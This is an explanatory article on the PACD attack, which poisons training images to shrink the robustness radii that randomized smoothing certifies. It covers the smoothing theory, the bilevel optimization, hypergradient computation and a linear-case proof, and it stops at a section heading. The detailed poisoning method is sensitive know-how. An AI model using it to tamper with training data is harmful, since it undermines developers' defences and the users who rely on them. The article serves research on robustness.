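# Data poisoning that shrinks the robustness radii certified by randomized smoothing

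## Randomized smoothing, certified radii and data poisoning

Randomized smoothing is a method for building image classifiers that give each image a label and a certified radius, which is a distance. Any change to the image smaller than that distance is guaranteed not to alter the label. Data poisoning is an attack that tampers with the examples a model learns from. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack named PACD that makes certified radii much smaller by slightly changing the training images.

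### Attacks on inputs and attacks on training data

An attacker can take an image that a neural network classifies correctly, add a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and get a different label. This is a test-time or evasion attack, in which the attacker changes only the input to a model that has already been trained. Most early defences withstood the attacks of their day but later failed against stronger ones. This is why people want certificates, which rule out every attack within a given distance of the original input, including attacks not yet invented.

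A poisoner acts at training time and does not need to alter the image that the finished model later receives. Such attacks are possible in practice because developers scrape training images from the web or collect them from strangers. Some poisoners attach wrong labels to images, which a careful reviewer can catch. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the pixels slightly and keeps the correct label, so a poisoned picture of a ship still looks like a ship and is still labeled "ship". The poisoning budget is the assumed limit on how many examples the attacker alters and by how much.

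Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a hidden response that the attacker later sets off by adding a trigger, such as a small sticker, to a test image. PACD needs no trigger. The attacker alters training images of a chosen class, which shrinks the certified radii of unaltered test images from that class.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Smoothing starts from a base classifier f, an ordinary trained network. Take an image x, add random Gaussian noise to every pixel, and record the label that f gives to the noisy copy. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often over all such copies:

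g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Here σ, the noise level, is the standard deviation of the noise, and N(0, σ²I) means that each pixel gets its own independent draw. Let pA be the probability of the most frequent label and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that g returns the same label everywhere within the distance

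R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ gives the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below a given value, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The distance is the l2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.0 allows one pixel to change from black to white, or a thousand pixels to change by 8/255 each.

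Votes on random noise can certify robustness to a deliberate attack because the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily. If the attacker moves the image from x to x + δ, the cloud of noisy copies keeps its shape and shifts by δ, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily when δ is short compared with σ. We know only that f returns class A on a share pA of the old cloud. Cohen and colleagues therefore look for the classifier that meets this condition and returns A least often on the new cloud. It has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with all its wrong answers on the side toward which the cloud moves. For this classifier, the probability of class A drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. Any real network with the same pA does at least as well. With two classes, A therefore keeps its majority if this probability exceeds one half, which happens when ‖δ‖ is below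 σΦ⁻¹(pA).

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a shorter proof that makes the two-term formula easier to understand. If the input moves by a distance d, Φ⁻¹ of any class's probability changes by at most d/σ. The gap between the top class's value and the runner-up's therefore shrinks by at most 2d/σ, so the two cannot meet until d reaches σ/2 times the original gap.

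The bound is also tight, meaning that no method can certify a larger radius from pA and pB alone. The theorem holds for any f, regardless of its architecture or training.

### How CERTIFY computes a radius

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling, in a procedure they call CERTIFY. With their usual settings it runs like this:

1. Run 100 noisy copies of the image through the base classifier and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
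2. Run 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many receive the candidate label.
3. From that count, compute a lower bound on pA that is wrong with probability at most α = 0.001.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the label with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second batch has to be fresh because a label may win a vote of 100 partly by luck, and reusing those votes would inflate the estimate. In the last step, CERTIFY replaces pB with 1 − pA, the highest probability the runner-up can have, which reduces the formula to its one-term form. This substitution never overstates the radius. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the two-term radius can be positive even when pA is below one half. If the leading class has 45% of the votes and the runner-up 30%, CERTIFY abstains, though the full formula at σ = 0.25 would give a radius of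 about 0.05.

An abstention has no certified radius, and *Robust Privacy* (2026) notes that leaving abstentions out of the statistics overstates the guarantee.

Sampling also limits the radius that CERTIFY can report. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on pA is 0.001 to the power 1/100,000, or about 0.99993, so the maximum radius is about 3.81σ, which is 0.95 at σ = 0.25. Raising the maximum to 4σ would take more than 200,000 copies per image.

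Suppose that, in a two-class problem with σ = 0.25, the base classifier gives the right label to 99% of noisy copies of one image and 60% of noisy copies of another. The radii are 0.25 × 2.33, about 0.58, and 0.25 × 0.25, about 0.06. (CERTIFY would report slightly smaller radii because it works from the lower bound.) The smoothed classifier labels both images correctly because it needs only a majority, but the radius depends on the size of that majority. An attacker who can push the vote from 99% down to 60% therefore removes about nine tenths of the radius without causing the smoothed classifier to make an error.

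The certified radius is most sensitive to changes in pA when pA is close to 1. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. A large radius can therefore shrink substantially when the top class loses fewer than one vote in a hundred.

### Scoring a whole test set

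Studies of poisoned smoothing repeatedly use two summary numbers. The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean certified radius over a test set, counting the radius as zero for every image that the smoothed classifier gets wrong or on which CERTIFY abstains. Mehra and colleagues use approximate certified accuracy (ACA) to mean the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a radius above zero. Cohen and colleagues use the term more generally, for the share certified at any chosen radius r. Mehra and colleagues report both ACR and ACA for the target class alone.

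ACR falls when the smoothed classifier makes more mistakes and also when the images it still classifies correctly have smaller radii. Dividing ACR by ACA separates these effects by giving the mean radius among the certified images.

Sun and colleagues want the field to stop using ACR. Their toy example has two equally common classes, σ = 1 and 200 noisy copies per image. A useless classifier that always returns the same class scores 0.913, because its radii on half the images are as large as the sampling allows. A classifier that gets 90% of noisy copies right on every image scores 0.909. With 100 copies per image, the second classifier scores higher. The criticism matters most when people use ACR to rank different methods. It is safer to compare a poisoned model with a clean one under the same method and number of samples, though even then a drop in ACR comes mostly from images that were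 easy to begin with.

### Three ways to train the base classifier

The theorem holds for any f, but a network trained only on clean pictures classifies noisy ones poorly and so gives tiny radii. Mehra and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found an ACR close to zero for the "ship" class. PACD targets three training methods that give larger radii.

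Gaussian augmentation, which Cohen and colleagues used, is the simplest training method for randomized smoothing. At each training step the developer adds fresh noise of level σ to every image, keeps the label, and trains as usual.

SmoothAdv, from Salman and colleagues, searches within a small l2 distance of each training image for the altered image on which the smoothed classifier does worst, then trains the base classifier on noisy copies of that image. The search has to target the smoothed classifier, because ordinary adversarial training, which searches for inputs that fool the base classifier, gave noticeably smaller certified numbers. Both the search and the training replace the smoothed classifier's vote with an average of the base classifier's class probabilities, because a vote count has no useful gradient.

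MACER, short for "maximizing the certified radius", omits the search. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) put the radius into the training loss, again in a soft version. The loss has an ordinary classification term and a penalty on each correctly classified image whose radius is below a threshold.

Zhai and colleagues compared the three on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25. The scores are those of the smoothed classifier, over all ten classes:

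| Training method | ACA | Certified at radius 0.5 | ACR | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 75% | 43% | 0.416 | 1.3 |
| SmoothAdv | 74% | 57% | 0.538 | 82.9 |
| MACER | 81% | 59% | 0.556 | 61.6 |

Gaussian augmentation and SmoothAdv have almost the same ACA here, but their average radii differ by nearly a third. So even without an attacker, the choice of training method can change the radii substantially while barely affecting the share of correct labels.

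### How people build smoothed classifiers now

Some recent work still trains the base classifier on noise. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) adds a penalty to this training that keeps the network's weight matrices from amplifying changes in the input. But much recent work instead uses denoised smoothing, which *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced. This method places a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of an ordinary pretrained classifier. The two together form the base classifier f, and the certificate still holds because the theorem allows any f.

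The early version needed a custom-trained denoiser. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) showed in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* that a public diffusion model can be used instead. Diffusion models generate pictures by learning to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths, so the developer finds the step in the model's schedule that matches σ, rescales the noisy image to match, runs a single denoising pass and gives the result to the classifier. With no further training, this method certified 71% of test images at radius 0.5 on ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes, which was 14 points above the previous best. At radius 3 it certified 13%, compared with 23% for the best noise-trained model.

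Denoised images differ from the real photographs the classifier learned from, a mismatch that *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) aims to reduce. Sometimes the denoiser removes the object entirely. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) therefore fine-tunes the classifier on denoised images but excludes those it classifies with low confidence, which it treats as a sign that denoising has spoiled them. Fine-tuning reintroduces a training set that an attacker could poison. However, Mehra and colleagues trained their models from scratch, so their measurements don't carry over directly to pipelines built from pretrained parts.

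Using a fixed noise level σ also limits certification. A low σ gives good accuracy at small radii but certifies nothing at large ones, while a high σ certifies larger radii but reduces accuracy at small ones. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose σ separately for each image. They use a second smoothed model to choose σ and certify that the choice stays constant near the image. The radius they report is the smaller of this model's radius and the classifier's. The extra model adds about 60% to the computation.

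### Offline and online certification

In offline certification, developers run the certifier on a held-out test set before deployment and get summary figures such as ACR and ACA. In online certification, the deployed system runs the certifier on each input and acts on the prediction only if the certified radius is large enough. Otherwise it abstains and a fallback takes over, perhaps a human operator or a slower model.

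Online certification protects against test-time attacks even though the system never sees the original image. If the image that arrives has a certified radius of 0.5 and the attacker moved it by less than 0.5, then the original lies inside the certified ball, and the classifier must give it the same label. Offline figures are averages over a test set, so they give no such assurance about a particular input, and they hold only if the inputs in use resemble that set.

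Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) applied this to training-time attacks in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*. A model that abstains on nearly every input is useless, so an attacker may target the radius instead of the label and leave the fallback to handle the whole workload. They tested a backdoor attack on certifiers that propagate bounds through the network, not on smoothing. Poisoning 1% of the training data cut the share of certified predictions by up to 95 percentage points. Smaller radii also cause more abstentions with a smoothed classifier when the system requires a minimum radius.

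Smoothing is slow to use online. CERTIFY took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on 2019 hardware, nearly all of it spent running the network 100,000 times. *LipNeXt* (2026) cites this computation and the small chance of a false certificate as reasons to prefer networks with deterministic guarantees. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) propose a faster test that replaces the 1,950 runs of their certification step with one. The test no longer gives a guarantee for each input and limits only the average rate at which the system approves a prediction that an attacker has flipped. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, it approved 56% of inputs, compared with 70% for full smoothing.

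## The attack as a two-level optimization problem

PACD ("poisoning against certified defenses") includes the victim's training run in the attacker's optimization problem, so that the poison still works when the victim uses a training method meant to produce large certified radii.

### Why ordinary poison is not enough

To motivate the attack, Mehra and colleagues first altered the training images of one class so that a network trained in the ordinary way would misclassify that class. They then trained networks on the same poisoned data using Gaussian augmentation, SmoothAdv or MACER with σ = 0.25. The target classes were "ship" in CIFAR-10 and the digit 8 in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The table gives the base classifier's accuracy on unaltered test images of the target class, averaged over five networks with different random starting weights.

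| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean data | CIFAR-10, poisoned data | MNIST, clean data | MNIST, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.71% | 0.36% | 99.28% | 60.08% |
| Gaussian augmentation | 88.84% | 88.38% | 98.99% | 98.31% |
| SmoothAdv | 79.48% | 74.95% | 99.18% | 99.31% |
| MACER | 87.12% | 88.54% | 99.21% | 98.31% |

After ordinary training on the poisoned data, the CIFAR-10 network recognized almost no ships. With Gaussian augmentation, the same data caused a drop of less than half a percentage point, well within the variation between runs. With SmoothAdv, the drop on CIFAR-10 was 4.5 points, but runs varied by about three points either way, so even this drop may be partly due to chance.

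The small size of the changes may partly explain this. The attacker changed each CIFAR-10 pixel value by at most 0.03, while the training noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 and changes at every step, so it can mask a faint pattern that an ordinary network would pick up. Size can't be the only reason, because PACD's changes are just as small and do work. Noise seems to protect against faint patterns that the attacker designed without accounting for the noise.

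The comparison covers only the accuracy of the base classifier. These figures show that ordinary poison fails to cause the errors it is designed to cause. They don't show how much it shrinks the radii, because a radius can shrink a lot before any label changes.

### What the attacker controls and knows

PACD's attacker can change the pixels of every training image in the target class but cannot change any label or any image in another class. In CIFAR-10, the target class makes up about 4,500 of the 45,000 images used for training. An l-infinity limit caps the change to each pixel value. With values scaled from 0 to 1, the cap is 0.1 for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 cap equals about 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

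Under this cap, a poisoned training image can lie further from the original than any radius certified at σ = 0.25. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 0.03 moves the image an l2 distance of about 1.66.

In the basic version of the attack, the attacker also knows a good deal about the victim:

- the training method and its loss function
- the noise level σ, which is the same when the attacker makes the poison, when the victim trains and when the victim certifies
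- the network architecture, which is ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10
- the rest of the training set, plus some held-out images of the target class

The attacker does not know the victim's random starting weights or the order in which the victim will train on the images. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, distinguish perfect-knowledge attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, from limited-knowledge attacks, in which the attacker works with substitute data or a substitute model. They defend the perfect-knowledge setting as a way to measure the worst case. PACD's basic setting is close to perfect knowledge, although Mehra and colleagues also tested the poison on victims with other training methods and deeper networks.

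Control over a whole class is also a strong assumption. An attacker who supplies or hosts the dataset could alter every ship image in it, but one who plants images on the web for a scraper to collect will reach only some of them.

### The outer and inner problems

PACD is a bilevel optimization problem, which means that one optimization problem contains another. Write u for the pixel values of all the poisoned images and θ for the weights of the base classifier. The outer problem belongs to the attacker:

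minimize over u: R(θ\*(u)), the average certified radius on held-out images of the target class,

subject to: every value in u stays within ε of its original.

The inner problem belongs to the victim, whose training determines the weights θ\*(u):

θ\*(u) = the θ that minimizes L(clean images and poisoned images; θ).

If the victim uses Gaussian augmentation, L is the usual cross-entropy loss, computed on noisy images. It is the average of −log z^y(x + η) over the training set, where η is fresh noise of level σ and z^y is the probability that the network gives to the correct label y.

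The attacker moves first and the victim responds. Mehra and Hamm (2019), in *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization*, trace this structure to the Stackelberg model, in which one party's choice alters what is best for the other. The victim does not know it is in a game and trains as well as possible on the data at hand. The attacker can influence the radii only through the weights that this training produces.

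The attacker uses about 500 held-out images from each dataset because it wants small radii on images that the victim has not trained on. The outer problem gives the attacker no incentive to keep these images correctly classified, since a misclassified image counts as radius zero, the best score the attacker can get from it.

The inner level can use the loss of any training method, and the outer level can use the score from any certification procedure, as long as that score is differentiable. The randomized smoothing score is not differentiable in its standard form.

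### A radius with a usable gradient

To improve the poison step by step, the attacker needs to know how the radii respond to a tiny change in the weights. CERTIFY computes its radius from a count of votes, and a tiny change in the weights usually flips no votes. The count's gradient is therefore zero, except at the rare points where a vote flips and the gradient does not exist. The true probability behind the count is differentiable, as Zhai and colleagues point out. The problem arises because CERTIFY estimates that probability from a finite number of yes-or-no samples.

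Mehra and colleagues replace the hard votes with soft ones, as SmoothAdv and MACER do. For each noisy copy, they take the probabilities from the network's last layer, called the softmax, and average them over the copies. The radius formula stays the same, with these averages in place of the vote shares:

r(x, y) = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(average probability of y) − Φ⁻¹(highest average probability of any other class)).

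Suppose a two-class network gives "ship" a probability of 0.8 on nine noisy copies and 0.3 on a tenth. The hard vote share is 0.9, which gives a radius of 0.32 at σ = 0.25. The soft average is 0.75, which gives a radius of 0.17. The attacker needs a radius that responds to small changes in the weights. If such a change lowers one of the 0.8s to 0.79, no vote changes, but the soft average and the soft radius both fall slightly.

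As the example shows, the soft radius can be well below the hard one. The gap is controlled by the inverse temperature, which multiplies the network's raw scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities. A high value puts nearly all the probability on the top class, so the soft average approaches the vote share, but if the value is too high, the probabilities stay near 0 and 1 and the gradient almost vanishes again. Mehra and colleagues used 16, the value Zhai and colleagues used in MACER.

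Zhai and colleagues also proved that the soft radius is a valid certified radius for a classifier that returns the label with the highest average probability. PACD does not depend on this proof, because it uses the soft radius only to search for poison. To measure the damage, Mehra and colleagues retrained networks and ran the ordinary CERTIFY procedure with hard votes. If the soft radius were a poor guide, the attack would be weaker, but the measured radii would still be correct.

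An attacker can also estimate a gradient from hard votes alone. Salman and colleagues tried this when attacking single test images and found the attack quite weak. They suspect that the estimate varies too much from one random sample to the next.

The soft radius, like the hard one, is most sensitive when the top probability is close to 1, where its gradient can grow without limit. MACER's threshold prevents this, but PACD's outer cost has no such threshold.

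### How a change in the pixels moves the trained weights

The attacker can now calculate how the average radius R changes with the weights, but still needs to know how the trained weights change with the poisoned pixels. The implicit function theorem gives this without any retraining. Measuring it directly would require retraining the network after each pixel change, which is impractical with millions of pixel values.

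At the end of training the weights sit at a minimum of L, where the gradient with respect to the weights is zero:

∇_θ L(u, θ\*(u)) = 0.

If the attacker changes u slightly and the victim trains again, the weights settle at a new minimum, where the gradient is again zero. The left side therefore stays at zero as u varies, so its total derivative with respect to u is zero as well:

∇²_uθ L + (dθ\*/du) · ∇²_θθ L = 0.

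The mixed derivative ∇²_uθ L describes how each pixel shifts the training gradient. The matrix ∇²_θθ L, called the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights move away from the minimum. Solving for the unknown term gives

dθ\*/du = −∇²_uθ L · (∇²_θθ L)⁻¹.

By the chain rule, the effect of the pixels on the average radius is

dR/du = −∇²_uθ L · (∇²_θθ L)⁻¹ · ∇_θ R.

This is the hypergradient. (The general formula has one more term, for any direct effect of u on the outer cost. That term is zero here because the poisoned pixels affect the radii only through the weights.)

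A small example shows what the Hessian does. Suppose the network is a single number θ, fitted to ten data points by minimizing half the sum of squared differences, so that training returns their mean. If the attacker controls one point, the mixed derivative is −1 and the Hessian is 10. The formula gives dθ\*/du = 1/10, which is correct because raising one of ten numbers by 1 raises their mean by 0.1. The nine clean points contribute 9 of the Hessian's 10, and this added curvature reduces the attacker's effect on θ.

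The derivation assumes that the inner problem has a single minimum for each u and that the Hessian has an inverse. Deep networks generally meet neither condition. Their loss has many minima, and it is often flat in some directions, in which case the Hessian has no inverse.

### Avoiding the inverse with ApproxGrad

Even when the inverse exists, nobody can compute it for a network of useful size. ResNet-20 has roughly 270,000 weights, so its Hessian has about 73 billion entries. The hypergradient does not need the whole inverse, however. It needs only the product of the inverse with one vector, q = (∇²_θθ L)⁻¹ · ∇_θ R, and q is the solution of the linear system

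∇²_θθ L · q = ∇_θ R.

Mehra and colleagues use ApproxGrad, an algorithm that starts from a guess for q and improves it by gradient steps that shrink the difference between the two sides. Each step multiplies the Hessian by a vector, which doesn't require computing the full Hessian. The product with q is the rate at which the training gradient changes as the weights move in the direction q, and standard software can find it with about as much computation as a few ordinary gradients. Once q is found, the hypergradient is −∇²_uθ L · q, which is another product of the same kind.

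The result is approximate in two ways, as *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) explains for this family of methods: training stops before it reaches the minimum, and the solver stops before it finds the exact q. Some theory supports stopping early. *Implicit differentiation for fast hyperparameter selection in non-smooth convex learning* (2021) credits Fabian Pedregosa with showing in 2016 that approximate gradients suffice when the inner problem is smooth. *On the Iteration Complexity of Hypergradient Computation* (2020) analyses how more training or solver steps improve accuracy but take more time. Its analysis assumes that the linear system always has a unique solution and that the inner steps converge to the true minimum. Neither is guaranteed for a deep network.

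Mehra and Hamm had already found that ApproxGrad failed to reach the true solution on small test problems whose Hessians have no inverse, even after they added a term to stabilize the linear system. Their penalty method reached the solution without needing the inverse, by adding the squared size of the inner gradient to the outer objective and increasing its weight over time. It also did better on a more realistic task, learning from CIFAR-10 images of which 25% had corrupted labels. Its classifier reached 79.7% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for ApproxGrad's. But they found the two methods comparable on a data poisoning problem with no limit on the changes.

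So PACD's hypergradients are probably rough, which suggests that a better solver would find stronger poison. The roughness doesn't cast doubt on the damage that Mehra and colleagues measured, because they measured it on networks retrained from scratch.

### One round of the attack

The poisoned set starts out as an exact copy of the target class. For a victim who uses Gaussian augmentation on CIFAR-10, one round then goes as follows:

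1. Draw a batch of 200 training images, of which 20 come from the poisoned set, and a batch of 20 held-out images of the target class.
2. Make noisy copies of each held-out image and average the network's probabilities over the copies. Drop the images that these averages misclassify, and compute the soft radius of the rest. The sum of these radii, divided by the size of the batch, is the outer cost.
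3. Add noise to the 200 training images and take 10 ordinary training steps on the weights.
4. Take 10 steps on the linear system to estimate q.
5. Compute the hypergradient and move the pixels of the 20 poisoned images a small distance in the direction that reduces the outer cost.
6. Pull any pixel value that has moved more than 0.03 from its original back to the limit, and store the images in the poisoned set.

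The attacker repeats this with new batches for 50 epochs. The network's weights change along with the poison, so the attacker never trains a network to completion between pixel adjustments.

As a side effect of step 2, misclassified images drop out of the outer objective and no longer affect the pixel updates. The updates then depend on the images that still have a positive radius.

### Why the attacker keeps restarting the network

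Mehra and colleagues reset the network's weights to new random values after every few adjustments of the poison. Without these resets, the poison would become tuned to one network's weights. The victim will start from different random weights and may end up at a different minimum, where the same pixel changes might have little effect. With the resets, only pixel changes that work against many different networks can persist, and Mehra and colleagues report that this helps the poison remain effective when a network is retrained from scratch.

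Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) had encountered the same problem earlier that year with *MetaPoison*, an attack that makes a network misclassify one chosen image. They found that poison built on a single network overfits to that network's weights at that point in training and doesn't work on a freshly initialized one. They addressed this more thoroughly than PACD does, by averaging the attack over 24 networks at different stages of training and resetting each one when it reached the end of its run.

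Huang and colleagues also compute the gradient differently. They take two training steps and differentiate through them to find how the poison changes the result. Unlike the hypergradient formula, this method doesn't assume that the network is at a minimum. That assumption is badly wrong just after a restart, because the weights are random and the training gradient is far from zero. PACD thus trades some accuracy in its hypergradient for poison that works on more than one network.

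### Changing the victim's training method

To attack MACER, Mehra and colleagues replace the inner loss with MACER's own. For each image, the loss is

−log(average probability of y) + (λσ/2) · max(γ − m, 0),

where the second term applies only to correctly classified images. Here m is the gap between the two Φ⁻¹ values in the soft radius formula, γ is the gap above which the penalty disappears, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The victim now works to increase the soft radius on the training images, while the attacker works to decrease the same quantity on held-out ones. To save computation, the attacker uses two noisy copies per training image, whereas the victim later trains with 16. The poison therefore faces a stronger defence than the one the attacker designed it for.

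SmoothAdv is harder to fit into the scheme because its training already contains two opposed optimizations:

minimize over θ: the maximum, over x′ within a set l2 distance of x, of −log(average of z^y(x′ + η) over noisy copies).

Adding the attacker's problem makes three levels, which Mehra and colleagues reduce to two with an approximation. They first run a short search for the worst-case version of every image in the batch, clean or poisoned, and then train on those versions with Gaussian augmentation. After each round they search again with the updated network. Because they treat the images as fixed during training, the hypergradient leaves out how the victim's search would respond to a change in the weights. They also take one training step per round here instead of 10.

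The victim in this experiment also runs a light version of SmoothAdv, with a two-step search and one noisy copy per image. With one copy there is no average to attack, so the search can target only the base classifier's output on that copy. Mehra and colleagues acknowledge that more copies would give larger certified radii and say they used one to save time. Their SmoothAdv results therefore apply to a light version of the defence, and a victim who uses more computation in training might do better or worse.

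### Cost

The time to compute one hypergradient grows in proportion to V × T, where V is the number of weights and T is the number of inner training steps. ApproxGrad's largest advantage over older methods is its lower memory use. According to Mehra and Hamm's comparison, differentiating backward through the training steps takes similar time but requires storing the weights from every step, so memory grows with T. Differentiating forward multiplies the time by the number of values the attacker controls, which is 61,440 for just 20 CIFAR-10 images. ApproxGrad stores only the current weights, the current poison and q.

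Mehra and colleagues did not try ImageNet, which they leave for future work. They explain that the bilevel problem would take too much computation to solve because the optimization would have to run over a very large number of batches. This limit on the attacker's computing power is not evidence that models trained on ImageNet resist such poison. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) mentions a method that needs less computation and did poison networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, although its goal was to change the labels of chosen images.

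### Earlier and later bilevel attacks

Poisoning attacks differentiated through the victim's optimality conditions before deep learning became part of this field. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) did so in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, for a simple classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. The training solution changes smoothly as one data point moves, so they could calculate which way to move the point. In their example runs, one mislabeled point among 100 training images of handwritten digits raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

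Neural networks were harder to poison because nobody could solve their training problem exactly. Muñoz-González and colleagues differentiated through the training steps, running training in reverse to recover the earlier weights without storing them. Huang and colleagues write that this attack did not work on deep networks. Their two-step method was the first to poison deep networks trained from scratch while keeping the labels correct.

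All these attacks aim to cause errors. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), another survey, describes two usual forms, in which the attacker either maximizes the model's overall loss or minimizes a loss that is low when the model gives a particular wrong answer. PACD takes its solver from this earlier work but uses a certified radius as the outer objective and robust training as the inner problem.

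Bilevel poisoning has since become considerably stronger. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) compute exact gradients through an entire training run. They save the state of training at a few points and rerun the training in between as needed, which keeps memory use and running time manageable. By replacing 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, they cut accuracy over all ten classes from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point under the same conditions.

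With standard training code, exact gradients were often infinite or useless, so Engstrom and colleagues had to make the training procedure smoother, for example by changing how the network pools neighbouring pixels. When they trained a network the standard way on the same poisoned data, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%.

Their attacker has more freedom than PACD's because it can give the poisoned images any valid pixel values and change the labels. It also targeted the accuracy of an ordinary network, but the method only requires the finished model's score to be differentiable, as the soft radius is. An attacker could therefore apply the method to PACD's outer problem without assuming that the network has reached a minimum.

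## How shifted training points shrink the radius: the linear case

PACD only approximates the best poison for a deep network, but Mehra and colleagues solve the two-level problem exactly for a linear classifier. The best attack shifts every training point of the target class away from the other class, as far as the attacker is allowed. Training then moves the boundary in the same direction, closer to the unaltered test points of the target class.

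### The radius is the distance to the boundary

A linear classifier for two classes has a flat boundary, which in one dimension is a single threshold. Cohen and colleagues proved that smoothing does not change this classifier's predictions. The noisy copies of a point spread evenly in all directions, so more than half of them land on the point's side of the boundary and decide the majority vote.

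If a point lies at a distance r from the boundary, a noisy copy stays on the same side with probability Φ(r/σ). Substituting this probability for pA in the radius formula σΦ⁻¹(pA) gives r, so the certified radius equals the distance to the boundary at any noise level. The base and smoothed classifiers are identical in the linear case, so the accuracy figures for linear classifiers below apply to both.

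### Where training puts the threshold

Mehra and colleagues take one-dimensional data with n training points in each class. The target class has label −1 and mean m, and the other class has label +1 and a larger mean M. The attacker can move each target point by up to ε in either direction. The victim fits a line f(x) = wx + b to the labels y by minimizing the average of (f(x) − y)². The classifier returns the sign of f(x). Squared loss is unusual for classification, but it gives a formula for the trained w and b, so the attacker no longer has an inner problem to solve.

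Write m′ for the mean of the target points after poisoning. At the best b, the errors f(x) − y average to zero. The labels also average to zero because the classes are the same size, so the line must cross zero at the overall mean of the training points. The threshold is therefore

t = −b/w = (m′ + M)/2,

halfway between the two class means. The best slope w has the same sign as M − m′. As long as the poisoned target points keep the lower mean, the classifier returns the target label below t.

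Adding Gaussian augmentation to this loss would not change the threshold, so training noise gives no protection in this model. Averaged over fresh noise, augmentation adds w²σ² to the loss, which flattens the line without moving the point where it crosses zero.

### Why the best poison is a full shift

For allowances smaller than the distance between the class means, the proof takes three steps:

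1. A target test point x has the radius t − x if it lies below t, and zero otherwise. Lowering t never increases this radius, so the attacker wants t as low as possible.
2. The poison affects t only through m′, so the attacker wants m′ as low as possible.
3. The mean m′ is lowest when every target point moves down by the full ε. It is then m − ε, and the threshold has fallen by ε/2.

This is the first part of Mehra and colleagues' Theorem 1, and it holds for classes of any shape. The boundary moves half as far as the poisoned points because the other class's mean stays fixed. A target test point that was more than ε/2 from the boundary loses ε/2 of its radius, and one that was closer loses all of it.

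The attacker moves the target points away from the other class, which makes the training classes easier to separate. A developer who checks how well the model fits its training data will therefore see an improvement. The damage appears only on clean test points, which have not moved.

### Reversing the classifier

If ε is larger than M − m, the attacker can also move the target points up past the other class, so that m′ exceeds M. The slope then turns negative, and the classifier returns the target label above t instead of below it. The attacker now wants t as high as possible and moves every target point up by ε.

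Theorem 1 describes both solutions as locally optimal, meaning that no small change improves them, but does not rank them. Their ranking follows if the target class is symmetric about its mean. With such a large allowance, the classifier gets only one tail of the target class right under either solution. That tail starts (ε − (M − m))/2 from the target mean after the downward shift and (ε + (M − m))/2 after the reversal. The reversal leaves a smaller tail, so it does more damage whenever it is possible.

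An allowance this large hardly fits clean-label poisoning in one dimension, because the poisoned points lie past the typical points of the other class. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who adds a few extreme points instead of altering existing ones. They found that the best attack again either moves the threshold or reverses the slope, depending on the spread of the classes and the range of values the attacker may use.

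### Altering only part of the class

The threshold depends on the target points only through their mean, so altering a fraction a of them by ε has the same effect as altering all of them by aε (Corollary 2 of Mehra and colleagues). For example, shifting a tenth of the points by 0.1 is equivalent to shifting every point by 0.01. Mehra and colleagues state the corollary only for large allowances, but their proof for the downward shift doesn't use that condition.

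An attacker who controls a tenth of the class must therefore make changes ten times as large to do the same damage, and larger changes are easier to notice. This exact tradeoff depends on squared loss, under which a distant point strongly affects the fitted line even when it lies on the correct side. Under cross-entropy, such a point has almost no effect, so a few large shifts away from the boundary would achieve less than Corollary 2 suggests.

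### An example with two Gaussian classes

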